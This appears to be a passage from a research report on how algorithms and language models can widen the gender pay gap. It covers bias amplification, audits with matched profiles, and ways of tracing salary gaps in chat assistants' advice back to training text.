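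The classifier is right about 55 percent of people, and no other rule does better. A rule that predicted yes for a random 55 percent of the men and 45 percent of the women would preserve the gap but be right only 50.5 percent of the time. Comparing the classifier's accuracy by gender wouldn't reveal that it widens the gap, because it is wrong about 45 percent of each group. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which studies automated scoring of English learners, shows that amplification arises when a model gives one group more false positives and the other more false negatives. This classifier's mistakes are all false positives for men and all false negatives for women, which adds 45 + 45 = 90 points to the gap.

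Better features reduce the effect. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) derives a formula for how often the most accurate possible classifier overpredicts the more common answer. The table below applies it separately to the men and women in this example, assuming the classifier also has each person's test score. Scores follow a bell curve, and people above the pay line score higher on average by the amount in the first column.

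| Difference in average score (standard deviations) | Yes to men | Yes to women | Predicted gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 55% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 34% | 32 points | 61% |
| 1 | 59% | 41% | 18 points | 69% |
| 2 | 56% | 44% | 12 points | 84% |

Even a fairly good classifier widens the original 10 points a little. Leino and colleagues show that removing this part of the amplification always lowers accuracy. They also find a second part that developers can remove without lowering accuracy. This second part arises because, with too few training examples, the standard training procedure gives weak features too much weight. If most of those features point towards one answer, the model gives that answer too often.

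The widening in the table comes entirely from turning probabilities into answers. The classifier's probabilities average 55 percent for men and 45 percent for women, which matches the original gap. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) measured the same effect in a commercial voter file that labels people with their most likely race. In North Carolina, the file labeled 28.2 percent fewer voters as African American than had reported that race themselves. Picking the most likely label accounted for 11.9 points of the shortfall, and inaccurate probabilities for the rest. Choosing the labels jointly, so that the totals matched the probabilities, removed the first part with a negligible loss of accuracy. A pay auditor can separate the two sources by measuring the gap first in the probabilities and then in the answers.

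Least-squares models that predict an amount of pay are less prone to widening the gap, because they reproduce the average gap if they include gender. If they leave gender out, they predict a smaller gap, as long as the penalty falls on women.

To study which models amplify bias most, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, trained image classifiers on pictures in which colour inversion represented group membership. Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the correct answer, and it was worst in very small and very large models. A pay table with a gender column seems prone to amplification, since gender is trivial to read and pay is hard to predict, but the experiments didn't include pay data.

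A newer paper, *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024), defines amplification differently. It compares the difference in error between two groups under one shared model with the difference under separate models for each group. It finds that a shared model can amplify the difference even when the groups are the same size, and that stopping training at the right time may prevent this. An error-based measure like this would not flag a classifier that accepts every man and rejects every woman if its error rate is the same for both groups. An auditor who reads that a model "does not amplify bias" should check which definition the developer used.

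### Predicting occupations from biographies

Amplification can affect pay through the jobs that a system suggests or the candidates it shows to recruiters. The best-known evidence comes from *Bias in Bios* (2019), by De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues. They collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, and inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. They removed each biography's opening sentence, which names the occupation, and trained three classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. One used only which words appeared, another averaged numerical representations of the words, and the third was a neural network that read the words in order.

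For each occupation, the team compared the classifier's true positive rates for women and men, meaning the share of each gender in that occupation that it identified correctly. Each gender's rate tended to be lower in occupations where that gender was scarce. The correlation between the gap in these rates and women's share of the occupation was between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on the classifier.

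Women were 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6 percent of those the word-based classifier recognised, because it recognised 71 percent of the male surgeons and 54.5 percent of the female ones. In general, the ratio of women to men among the people recognised is the original ratio multiplied by women's true positive rate and divided by men's, so the underrepresented gender's share falls whenever its rate is lower. A recruiter's shortlist would also include people wrongly labelled as surgeons, whom this calculation leaves out.

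Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" narrowed the gaps and barely changed accuracy, but the correlation was still between 0.71 and 0.74. A separate classifier still guessed the person's gender correctly from the remaining text 65.5 to 68.2 percent of the time, in a sample where chance would give 50 percent.

The team also removed first names from the biographies and swapped the other gender words to test the effect on predictions. Predictions changed for 4.6 to 12.2 percent of biographies, depending on the classifier. Some of the changes were between lower-paid and higher-paid occupations. The word-based classifier labelled some male paralegals correctly only after the swap, and it had originally labelled 7.1 percent of them as attorneys.

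The pattern also appears in models newer than these classifiers. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) found lower true positive rates for women than for men in most of the language models it tested, on data that sometimes had more than four men for every woman. The gap was largest in the model further trained on those data.

### Retraining on pay that the model set

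If an employer uses a model to set pay and later retrains it on the resulting payroll, the model learns from its own decisions. Suppose the invented firm lets a model set every salary, gradually replaces its staff with the same mix of people, and promotes women as rarely as before. The arithmetic gives these results.

| Features in the model | Pay gap after full turnover | Penalty for being a woman | Penalty for a career break |
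|---|---|---|---|
| Seniority and gender | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Seniority | 6.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Seniority and career break | 7.26 | 0 | 2.20 |

The first model preserves the gap indefinitely. The second ends unequal pay within grades but keeps an inflated reward for seniority that originally came from the firm's men in the data. The third is worse because it makes the firm pay people less for a career break, which it never did before. If the auditor adds gender back and retrains, the penalty for a break stays at 2.20, so it no longer looks like a proxy for gender. It is now the firm's actual pay rule, and every retrained model will fit it perfectly.

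This calculation uses an invented firm, and most of what researchers know about such loops also comes from theory or simulation. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds in which the people the classifier correctly recognised became the next round's candidates, and the scarcer gender's share fell steadily. Real occupations also take in newcomers whom no classifier has filtered, which would slow the decline. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, cites work by Mishler and Dalmasso showing that a model trained to be fair can become unfair once its predictions shift the data.

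An experiment by Agan, Cowgill and Gee provides direct evidence for one link in the loop. Recruiters offered more to candidates who disclosed higher past salaries, so a low salary now can reduce a later offer. But the experiment involved human recruiters and a single offer. Measuring the whole loop at a real employer would require payroll records from before and after several retrainings.

### A Brazilian study of technology workers

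The evidence in *Impacts of Social Factors in Wage Definitions* (De Quadros, Magalhães and colleagues, 2023) doesn't support its conclusion that complex models are less susceptible to social bias than simple ones. If that conclusion is true, an employer could reduce the problem just by choosing a different algorithm.

They selected about 71,000 graduates in computing jobs in the state of São Paulo from Brazil's official employment register for 2019. Among White and Asian workers without disabilities, men's median pay was 5.68 times the minimum wage and women's was 4.95 times. The team then trained models to predict workers' salary bands and compared "objective" features, such as occupation, education and hours, with "social" ones (gender, race, disability and age).

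The complex model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It was right about 26 percent of the time with objective features alone. Social features alone gave no usable pattern, but adding them to the objective ones made the forest more accurate. The simple model was label propagation, which assigns each worker the salary band of similar workers. It scored about 20 percent with objective features, 24 percent with social features and 28 percent with both. The team inferred that social features are decisive for label propagation but only complementary for the random forest.

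Label propagation needs a lot of computing power, so the team ran it on only about 6,000 workers, from any industry and without the salary limits they had set for the forest. The method also normally learns from about a tenth of its rows, which would be some 600 workers here, while the forest had tens of thousands. Any of these differences could explain why the models used the features differently.

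The accuracy figures are also too low to support strong conclusions about gender, because the forest may have learned little about pay. It chose among seven salary bands, so the most common band must contain at least 14 percent of workers, and probably more, since salaries were unevenly spread. Always guessing that band might therefore score nearly as well as the forest's 26 percent.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if the models were accurate, because the team measured accuracy and not the gap in predictions. A forest trained without gender can still predict lower pay for women from their occupations and hours. The result with both sets of features is evidence against the claim, because if social features made the forest more accurate, particularly for the lowest and highest salaries as the team reports, the forest was using them.

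The study's statistical tests have a separate flaw. For each pair of groups, the team assumed that men's pay tends to be at least as high as women's, tested whether the data contradicted this, and treated the assumption as confirmed when the data didn't. But failing to reject an assumption isn't evidence for it, and almost any assumption would pass such a test if the sample were very small. The conclusion happens to be right for the largest groups. Their p-values were 0.999 or higher, so a test in the other direction would have given clear evidence that men earned more. The team also treated the assumption as confirmed for White and Asian workers with disabilities, where the p-value was 0.89 and the reversed test would have given about 0.11, which falls short of the usual standard.

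In a fair comparison, researchers would train both models on the same workers and salary bands, with and without the social features, and report the average predicted salary for men and for women each time.

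## Pay recommendations from language models for matched men and women

In a matched-profile audit, an auditor describes the same worker to a model twice, changing only the gender cues, and compares the salaries the model proposes. An auditor can do this even though a chat assistant has no gender column to delete and usually no record of what its users earn. Economists have used the same method to test employers, sending them pairs of invented applications under different names.

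A matched-profile audit, like changing the gender field in a table of workers, misses low pay recommendations that apply equally to men and women in the same job. If a model recommends too little pay for every nursery worker, the audit shows no gap, even though most nursery workers are women.

### Designing the audit

A profile can convey gender through a plain statement, a line of pronouns, a title or a first name, but each of these also carries other information. A name may suggest a person's race, age or social class, so auditors test many names. "Mrs." reveals that a woman is married. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) included profiles with no pronouns and found that listing pronouns has an effect of its own. GPT-4o recommended $1,452 more to employees who gave he/him pronouns than to those who gave none, and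 $644 more to those who gave she/her. An auditor who compared only the she/her profiles with those without pronouns would have concluded that the model favours women, although it recommended about $800 less to women than to men.

Everything else in the two profiles should match, including occupation, experience, education and city. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) used an automatic check to reject any difference between versions of a résumé other than the cues they had inserted. The auditor also has to decide how much detail to give the model. A bare profile leaves more room for assumptions about the person, so it may produce a larger gap than a full résumé.

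Language models usually choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature, so the same prompt can produce different answers. An auditor needs to know how much those answers vary before attributing a difference to gender. Keita and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to suggest jobs for eight résumés, and compared the top five titles in pairs of lists. Lists for a man and a woman with the same résumé shared, on average, 53 percent of their distinct titles, while two lists for the same person shared 52 percent, so the incomplete overlap between the man's and woman's lists is not in itself evidence of unequal treatment.

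Proposed salaries vary too, but with enough résumés an auditor can detect even a small gap. In the main part of the study, GPT-4o-mini's estimates were $899 higher on average for the male version of a résumé, and the difference had a standard deviation of about $3,000 across résumés. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of résumés. With 2,484 résumés it is about $60, so chance can't plausibly explain a gap of $899. With 30 résumés it would be about $550, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

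Prompt wording can matter more than gender. Geiger and colleagues asked four versions of ChatGPT to suggest an opening offer for a new employee at Google, writing some prompts as the employee and others as the hiring manager. GPT-4 suggested about $23,000 more on average in response to the employee's prompts. The gender gap was about $1,000 in men's favour when the employee asked, and no version showed a significant gap between "he" and "she" when the manager asked. An audit that tries only one wording could miss the gap or overstate it.

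Developers update their models often, so auditors have to record the exact version they tested. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports separate results for the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter sizes of Meta's Llama 2, but its list of versions gives the 13-billion file for both, so readers can't tell whether the larger model was tested.

Auditors often test many models, jobs and prompts, and about one test in twenty will pass the usual 5 percent threshold when no real difference exists. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which reduces false alarms but makes real effects harder to detect. With the hiring manager's wording, for example, GPT-4o recommended $551 more for women than for men. The p-value was 0.006 after a correction for 48 tests, but Geiger and colleagues did not count the difference as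 significant because they had set a threshold of 0.0005.

A statistically significant gap can also be too small to matter, so an audit should report its size in dollars and as a share of pay. Gerszberg and colleagues measure bias as one minus the p-value, averaged over pairs of genders, which rises with more queries even if the pay gap stays the same. Reporting both the mean and the median also helps, because models tend to propose salaries in steps of $5,000. When employees asked GPT-4o for advice, the median salary it suggested was $140,000 for men and $135,000 for women, although the means differed by only $809.

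### Salary advice from models in use in 2026

The best evidence on recent models comes from Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026). *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* reports two studies with 86,000 queries in total. The exploratory study used 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiation advice, based on how professionals had used an AI coaching tool. The invented users stated their gender, were 35 or 45 years old, and worked as marketing managers, computer and information systems managers or management consultants. Men received higher salary recommendations than women in all six combinations of age and job, by $2,408 on average.

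For the confirmatory study, the team registered its hypotheses in advance and sent 20,000 queries to each of four models. This time only first names and pronouns conveyed gender. All four models recommended that men ask for more pay than women. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in between.

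The pooled gap is $5,820, but about two-thirds of that comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other three models average roughly $2,450. Born and colleagues therefore put more weight on the fact that all four gaps run in the same direction than on the pooled figure. For a user, the choice of model still matters a great deal. On a salary of $150,000, a gap of $15,915 is more than 10 percent, while a gap of $1,594 is about 1 percent.

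The models also proposed wider negotiating ranges for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6's range spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women. The team interprets this as encouraging men to consider a wider set of outcomes. The difference could also be a side effect of the higher targets for men, since a range of plus or minus 20 percent is wider around a larger number.

Besides recommending pay, the models ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the models tended to rank the term higher for women, and a ratio below 1 means they tended to rank it higher for men.

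| Term | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

The models ranked ten terms significantly higher for women and fourteen higher for men. Only wellness programmes showed no difference. The same pattern had appeared in the open-ended study, where 80 percent of the model's references to childcare support were in advice to women and 89 percent of its references to client engagement were in advice to men.

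To check whether these differences follow a stereotype, the team asked 500 American adults to rate how strongly each term is associated with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The more strongly people linked a term with caregiving, the less the models prioritised it for men relative to women (rank correlation −0.71), even though none of the invented users had mentioned children.

These priorities could affect pay as much as the salary target does. A woman who spends the negotiation on remote work and never raises stock options may end up with a smaller compensation package even if she asks for the same salary as a man. An audit that measures only the proposed salary would miss this difference.

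The results cover English-language queries about American jobs. The confirmatory study also used only names that Americans tend to associate with White people, so it can't show whether the gap differs for, say, Black women.

### Names, pronouns and gendered wording

Women's applications and references more often use words like "supportive", and men's more often use words like "decisive", so Keita and colleagues varied the descriptions in their profiles as well as the names. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. In one example, an administrator applies as Mrs. Emily Walker, with she/her pronouns and the descriptions "understanding" and "people manager", and also as Mr. Ryan Allen, with he/him pronouns and the descriptions "technical" and "technical lead". Both versions have the same career history,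 schooling and list of skills.

Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of a regular recruiter and once as a senior personnel expert trained in fairness. The male version had the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by $756 to $2,715, or 0.98 to 2.82 percent of the female version's average. The team repeated the analysis in 48 ways, varying choices such as how to treat extreme salaries, and the gap favoured men every time. The fairness-trained role didn't consistently narrow the gap.

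These figures don't show how much of the gap comes from gender itself, because the names and the descriptive words changed together. To separate the two, the team ran another experiment on 300 of the résumés with four of the models. Some versions combined a man's name, title and pronouns with the words normally given to women, and others did the reverse. The table gives the effects on estimated salary as percentages. A plus sign means the male name or the male-coded wording raised the estimate.

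| Model | Role | Name, title and pronouns | Descriptive wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Recruiter | −0.41 (not significant) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | Recruiter | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | Recruiter | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | Recruiter | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Senior expert | −0.19 (not significant) | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek | Senior expert | +0.45 (not significant) | +1.51 | +1.96 |
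| Llama | Senior expert | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | Senior expert | +0.47 (not significant) | +2.85 | +3.32 |

Changing only the name, title and pronouns raised men's estimates significantly in four of the eight cases, where it accounted for 32 to 59 percent of the combined gap. The wording raised estimates in all eight.

The wording effect is harder to interpret as gender bias. A phrase such as "technical lead" may suggest a more senior job than "people manager", and a model that recommends higher pay for it would do so for a woman too. A language model generated the female-coded and male-coded phrases, and nobody checked with human readers that they implied equal seniority. So the headline range of 0.98 to 2.82 percent probably overstates how much these models respond to gender alone. But if women describe themselves, or are described, in less assertive words, a model that recommends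 lower pay for those words will recommend lower salaries for women even if it doesn't respond to their names.

The team also told the models to base the salary only on the name, while still showing them the whole résumé. The gap grew in eight of the ten combinations and reached 4.3 percent for Mistral in the recruiter role. This works as a stress test, since few employers would give this instruction and it may lead the model to rely on gender.

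### What older models recommended

The paper Gerszberg and colleagues posted in 2026 grew out of a 2024 thesis and tested the oldest models, from 2023 and early 2024. They gave each model 120 résumés under 50 men's and women's names, or under 25 gender-neutral names with three sets of pronouns. On average, every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less than men.

In the paper's largest gap, Mistral recommended 89 cents for women for each dollar it recommended for men. This result came from five consulting résumés, with pronouns included and a prompt that asked for fairness. The paper tested more than a thousand combinations of model, industry, prompt and type of name, and the largest gap among so many will be high partly by chance. Across all industries, Mistral's gap was under 3 cents.

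Geiger and colleagues audited versions of ChatGPT released between June 2023 and May 2024. They sent each version 98,800 prompts, at a total cost of $107.60, varying the new employee's pronouns, university and degree subject. Recommendations for men and women differed by about $1,000, roughly 1 percent of the recommended salary. Degree subject had a larger effect, as changing it from history to computer science raised the recommendation by about $18,500. Listing Hogwarts, a fictional school, as the candidate's university raised the recommendation by $1,397 on average compared with listing no university.

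The gender gap looks minor in that comparison, but paying women less for being women is unlawful, unlike preferring one degree to another. Users also have little reason to trust the pay figures of a model that rewards a degree from Hogwarts, because a model that rewards a degree from a school that doesn't exist isn't estimating market pay with much care.

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, tested four models from 2024 and found that the bias they measured depended heavily on the task. When they told a model to answer exam questions as a man, a woman or a member of another group, its accuracy hardly changed. Only 5 of 720 comparisons were significant, fewer than chance alone would usually produce. When the models marked a user's answers instead, some accepted the same answer more often from a woman than from a man, even if it was wrong.

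In the salary test, language models were asked what salary a junior or senior specialist in Denver should request. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 showed a significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Most of the comparisons were between ethnic groups or types of migrant, and only 40 were between men and women, so the count is little help in estimating the size of the gender gap. Still, a developer who had run only the exam test would have missed these differences.

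### Why women can be favoured in hiring and still get lower figures

Most hiring audits of recent models find that they favour women. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), thirteen models decided whether to give invented candidates a phone interview for real American vacancies. Each model judged 48,048 pairs of one man and one woman with the same record. The gap is the share of pairs in which only the man got an interview minus the share in which only the woman did. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, or (1,750 − 827) ÷ 48,048. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap.

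Other studies mostly found similar results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test by David Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models favored women across 70 professions. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that models selected White men less often than other groups. But in *FAIRE* (2025), a test of résumé ranking, two GPT-4o models ranked women higher, while two Claude 3.5 models ranked men higher.

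Gerszberg and colleagues used the same set of résumés to ask each model how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire the person and what to pay. On average, the models rated women as more qualified and were 14 percent more likely to hire them, but most offered them less money. With men's and women's names and the plain prompt, the hiring difference was significant for only two of the six models tested.

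The newer audits show the same pattern. Gao and colleagues and Born and colleagues both tested Llama 3.3 70B, which chose women for interviews slightly more often than men but told them to ask for $1,594 less. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated men and women equally in the hiring test but also gave women lower salary targets. Employers and developers therefore can't use a hiring audit that finds no bias as evidence that a model gives fair pay advice.

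The two results don't contradict each other, because choosing whom to interview and recommending a salary are different tasks. Gerszberg and colleagues asked about hiring and pay in separate queries, and the hiring queries included no salary, so lower pay doesn't explain why the models favored women.

One suggested explanation is that a model may overcompensate when a question looks likely to expose bias. A yes-or-no hiring decision is a more familiar example of such a question than a request for a number. The shift in hiring decisions between GPT-3.5 and later models fits this explanation, since developers have put more effort into training newer models to avoid discrimination. But the explanation remains a guess, and where in training the difference arises is a separate question.

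Hiring recommendations can also affect pay through the jobs people are recommended for. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) compared the advertised wages of jobs for which models recommended women with those for which they recommended men. The jobs for which women were recommended paid about 22 percent more with Ministral and about 15 percent more with Llama-3. Qwen showed no difference on average, and some other models recommended women for lower-paid jobs. For Llama-3.1, the difference disappeared after adjusting for occupation, place and type of job, such as full-time work or an internship. A model can thus recommend women more often than men overall and still recommend them for lower-paid jobs.

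### Audits that found no pay gap

The clearest null result comes from a study in which models invented workers instead of giving pay advice. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models generate more than 1.5 million American workers in 41 occupations, each with a gender and a salary. In official data for the occupations they could compare, the median gap was $7,592 in men's favour. In the invented profiles, it was zero for GPT-4, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, and $750 for Gemini 2.5. Among real software developers, men earned about $14,000 more than women, but three of the four models gave both the same salary.

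The comparison covers only the 11 to 24 occupations per model that had both genders and usable official figures, because the models tended to make everyone in a job the same gender. In a typical occupation, the workers that DeepSeek or Mistral invented were all men or all women. The result still suggests that a model can attach a salary to a job without adjusting it for gender.

The salary audits also contain null results. When the prompt came from the hiring manager, no version of ChatGPT showed a significant difference between "he" and "she". In the experiment with crossed wording, names and pronouns had no significant effect on GPT-4o-mini's responses. So a model may show a gap with one task or prompt and none with another, and language models don't always propose less for women.

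An average gap of zero can also hide effects on individuals. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no hiring gap overall, but it gave the two candidates different answers in nearly 8 percent of pairs. It chose only the man 1,873 times and only the woman 1,886 times. The records were the same, and the models ran at temperature zero to make their answers repeatable, so some people would have missed out on an interview because of little more than a name.

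Companies have released more capable models since these audits, and the results for earlier models don't establish how the newer ones behave. The newest model audited dates from April 2026 and was tested only on hiring. The large résumé study appeared in November 2026 but used older or smaller models, including GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since retired.

### Whether the advice merely reflects the facts

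Someone might object that lower figures for women are accurate. American women earn about 5 percent less than men on the usual adjusted measures, so a woman's likely salary may be a little lower than that of a man with the same record. The gaps in the résumé study, at 1 to 3 percent, are smaller than that. The same argument applies to priorities, since women may on average care more about flexible hours and a good adviser takes account of what people want.

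Born and colleagues reply that a model can infer little about a particular person from a group average. The invented users had revealed nothing about their families or preferences, so treating them according to the average for their gender is statistical discrimination, even if the average is correct. Preferences also depend on circumstances. The team cites research suggesting that men and women differ less in how much they want family-friendly terms when they can see the long-term cost in pay.

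The reply is strongest for salary targets, because asking for the forecast salary helps make the forecast come true. If a man can expect $100,000 for a job and a woman $97,000, a woman who asks for $97,000 is unlikely to get more. A preference for flexible hours wouldn't justify the lower request either, unless she had said she would accept less pay in exchange for them.

The objection is stronger for priorities. An adviser who never raised parental leave with anyone would serve many people badly, and most users would accept advice based on averages for their occupation or city. But a user who asks about a job usually doesn't expect the answer to depend on her first name. A chat assistant can also ask whether flexible hours matter to her, unlike a lender's scoring model, which receives only a completed form.

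A more practical version of the objection is that a lower request might protect a woman from losing the offer. Geiger and colleagues note that women who negotiate aggressively often face discrimination for it. If that were the reason, an honest adviser would explain the risk and let her decide. Most of these audits collected only a single number, often because the prompt told the model not to explain, so they can't show whether any such reason influenced the recommendation.

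The results also suggest that the models aren't just reporting facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B answered the same kinds of questions about the same kinds of candidates, but one model's pay gap was ten times the other's, so they can't both match the real difference. And if models simply repeated average pay, the salaries they invent for typical workers should show the official pay gap, but most show none.

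### What users do with the advice

None of these studies followed real people into a negotiation. Born and colleagues cite decades of research showing that people's expectations affect how they bargain and what they get, so a lower target could plausibly lead to lower pay. But a user may ignore the figure, check it against a salary website or ask several assistants. A very high request can also cost someone the offer, so asking for more isn't always better. Measuring the effect would take an experiment that randomly gave job seekers different advice and recorded what they asked for and what they were paid.

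People are also unlikely to notice the difference on their own, because a woman sees the advice she receives but not the advice a man would have received from the same assistant. An employer can at least compare what it pays men and women.

It is also unclear how often an assistant has information about a user's gender when asked about a salary. Few people state it in the question, but Sorokovikova and colleagues warn that assistants with a memory may already have it from earlier conversations, along with ethnicity or migration history. In their tests, combining such details made the differences larger. In 35 of 40 comparisons, the models recommended significantly higher pay to a "male Asian expatriate" than to a "female Hispanic refugee". Those tests stated the details in the prompt, so they don't show how an assistant would use details gathered over months of ordinary conversation.

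## Tracing a language model's pay gap to its training text

An audit of a model's answers can measure a pay gap but can't show what caused it. A developer who wrongly blames the training text may spend months filtering it when the cause was a line in the assistant's instructions. Researchers have several methods for investigating what causes a model's output. So far they have mostly used these methods to study which jobs a model links to men and women, and hardly ever the salaries it suggests for them.

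### How text becomes a salary figure

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make the word that came next more likely. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If a phrase is followed by "$120,000" in 45 percent of its appearances and by "$130,000" in the other 55 percent, the total penalty is lowest when the model gives the two figures those same probabilities. The model's probabilities therefore move towards the frequencies in the text, much as a pay model's predictions move towards group averages.

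Sentences about salaries seldom repeat word for word, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. A woman's name could lower the salary it gives in several ways. The training text may contain lower salaries near women's names even for the same job. Women's names may appear more often near junior posts, so the model associates a vague title such as "manager" with a smaller role when the name is a woman's. Many articles also state that women earn less.

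These effects are not inevitable. Van der Linden and colleagues tested four models, which ranked occupations by salary much as official statistics do, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.80. Yet three of the four typically gave men and women in the same job equal pay.

The way a developer turns probabilities into an answer also matters. Suppose a model has these probabilities for the next figure.

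| Suggested salary | After a man's name | After a woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | 35% | 45% |
| $130,000 | 45% | 40% |
| $140,000 | 20% | 15% |

If the model samples figures in these proportions (a temperature of 1), its suggestions average $128,500 for men and $127,000 for women, a gap of $1,500. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to total 100 percent, the gap is about $2,400. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the most likely figure, so the gap is $10,000. But if the woman's probabilities were 40, 42 and 18 percent, there would be no gap at a temperature of zero, though the averages at a temperature of 1 would still differ by $700.

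### Sources that an audit of answers can't separate

A model first learns to predict words from a body of text called pretraining text. Developers then train it further to make it a useful assistant. They may use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and preference training, which uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. When someone uses the assistant, it also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually doesn't see.

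Any of these stages, or the sampling settings, could produce a pay gap. In the salary audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap was about ten times as large as Llama 3.3 70B's. Born and colleagues could not explain the difference, because the models differ in their training text, later training and many other respects.

*The Model Hears You* (2025) gives an extreme example of a pay gap that comes from instructions. The researchers had GPT-4o listen to job candidates introducing themselves, with a system prompt that set a minimum salary of 50,000 for women and 80,000 for men. The model gave the figure set for the speaker's gender 97.7 percent of the time. An auditor who saw only the offers would find a gap of 30,000 and might blame the training text.

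An auditor with access to a model through an API can usually vary the system prompt and the temperature, and so test the effect of each. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) generated more than three million texts about workers under four sampling settings and several types of prompt. Setting and prompt type together explained less than 3 percent of the variation in how often the texts were about women. A salary figure could be more sensitive to these choices, as the example above shows.

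To separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, researchers need copies of the model saved at each stage, called checkpoints. To trace a pay gap to particular text, they need the training text. Commercial developers seldom publish either, so most of this research uses fully open models such as OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI.

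### Counting words in the training text

The most direct method is to count how often words for men and women appear near words for jobs. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) reports an early count from OntoNotes, a collection of texts used to train programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. More than 80 percent of the people and characters identified by a gendered pronoun were male, and mentions of males were more than twice as likely as mentions of females to include a job title.

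Thaler and colleagues studied Dolma, the text used to pretrain the language model OLMo. Dolma has about three trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. For each of 220 occupations, the team sampled 100,000 documents and counted gendered words in the sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8 percent. For most occupations, women made up a smaller share in the text than in the actual workforce.

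These counts cover only occupations. They could affect pay if a model has to choose or guess someone's job, but we can't tell from them what salaries it would propose to a woman and a man who are both accountants.

Counting salaries would be harder. The sentence "Maria told Tom that his salary would rise to $90,000" contains a woman's name, a man's name and one sum, so a program would have to work out whose pay it was. The auditor would then need to calculate both the raw pay gap in the text and a gap adjusted for occupation, because women's names may appear more often near lower-paid jobs.

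Even a good count shows only what a model could have learned. Showing that the text caused the model's behaviour takes an experiment.

### Association tests on word vectors

Before chat assistants existed, researchers looked for such links in word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and a program calculates it so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published what became the standard test. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For any word *w*,

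association = average cosine of *w* with male words − average cosine of *w* with female words

If "engineer" had an average cosine similarity of 0.30 with male words and 0.22 with female words, its association would be 0.08 towards men. To compare two sets of words, such as terms for careers and terms for family life, the test subtracts one set's average association from the other's and divides the result by the standard deviation of the associations across all the words.

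The test is especially useful for tracing because word vectors of this kind are learned directly from text, with no later training or system prompt that could cause the link it finds. But a link between "salary" and male words can't be converted into a dollar amount. Thaler and colleagues also cite research showing that such measures may be poorly correlated with how a system behaves in use.

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) applied a similar idea to age. They used the internal representations of GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, to place 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chief of staff", on one scale from female to male and another from young to old. Categories nearer the male end tended to be nearer the old end, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models showed the same pattern,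 and women also looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men.

The team then had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for named applicants in 54 occupations. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.92 years less experience. When ChatGPT scored résumés, it rated older applicants higher, and age raised men's scores more than women's.

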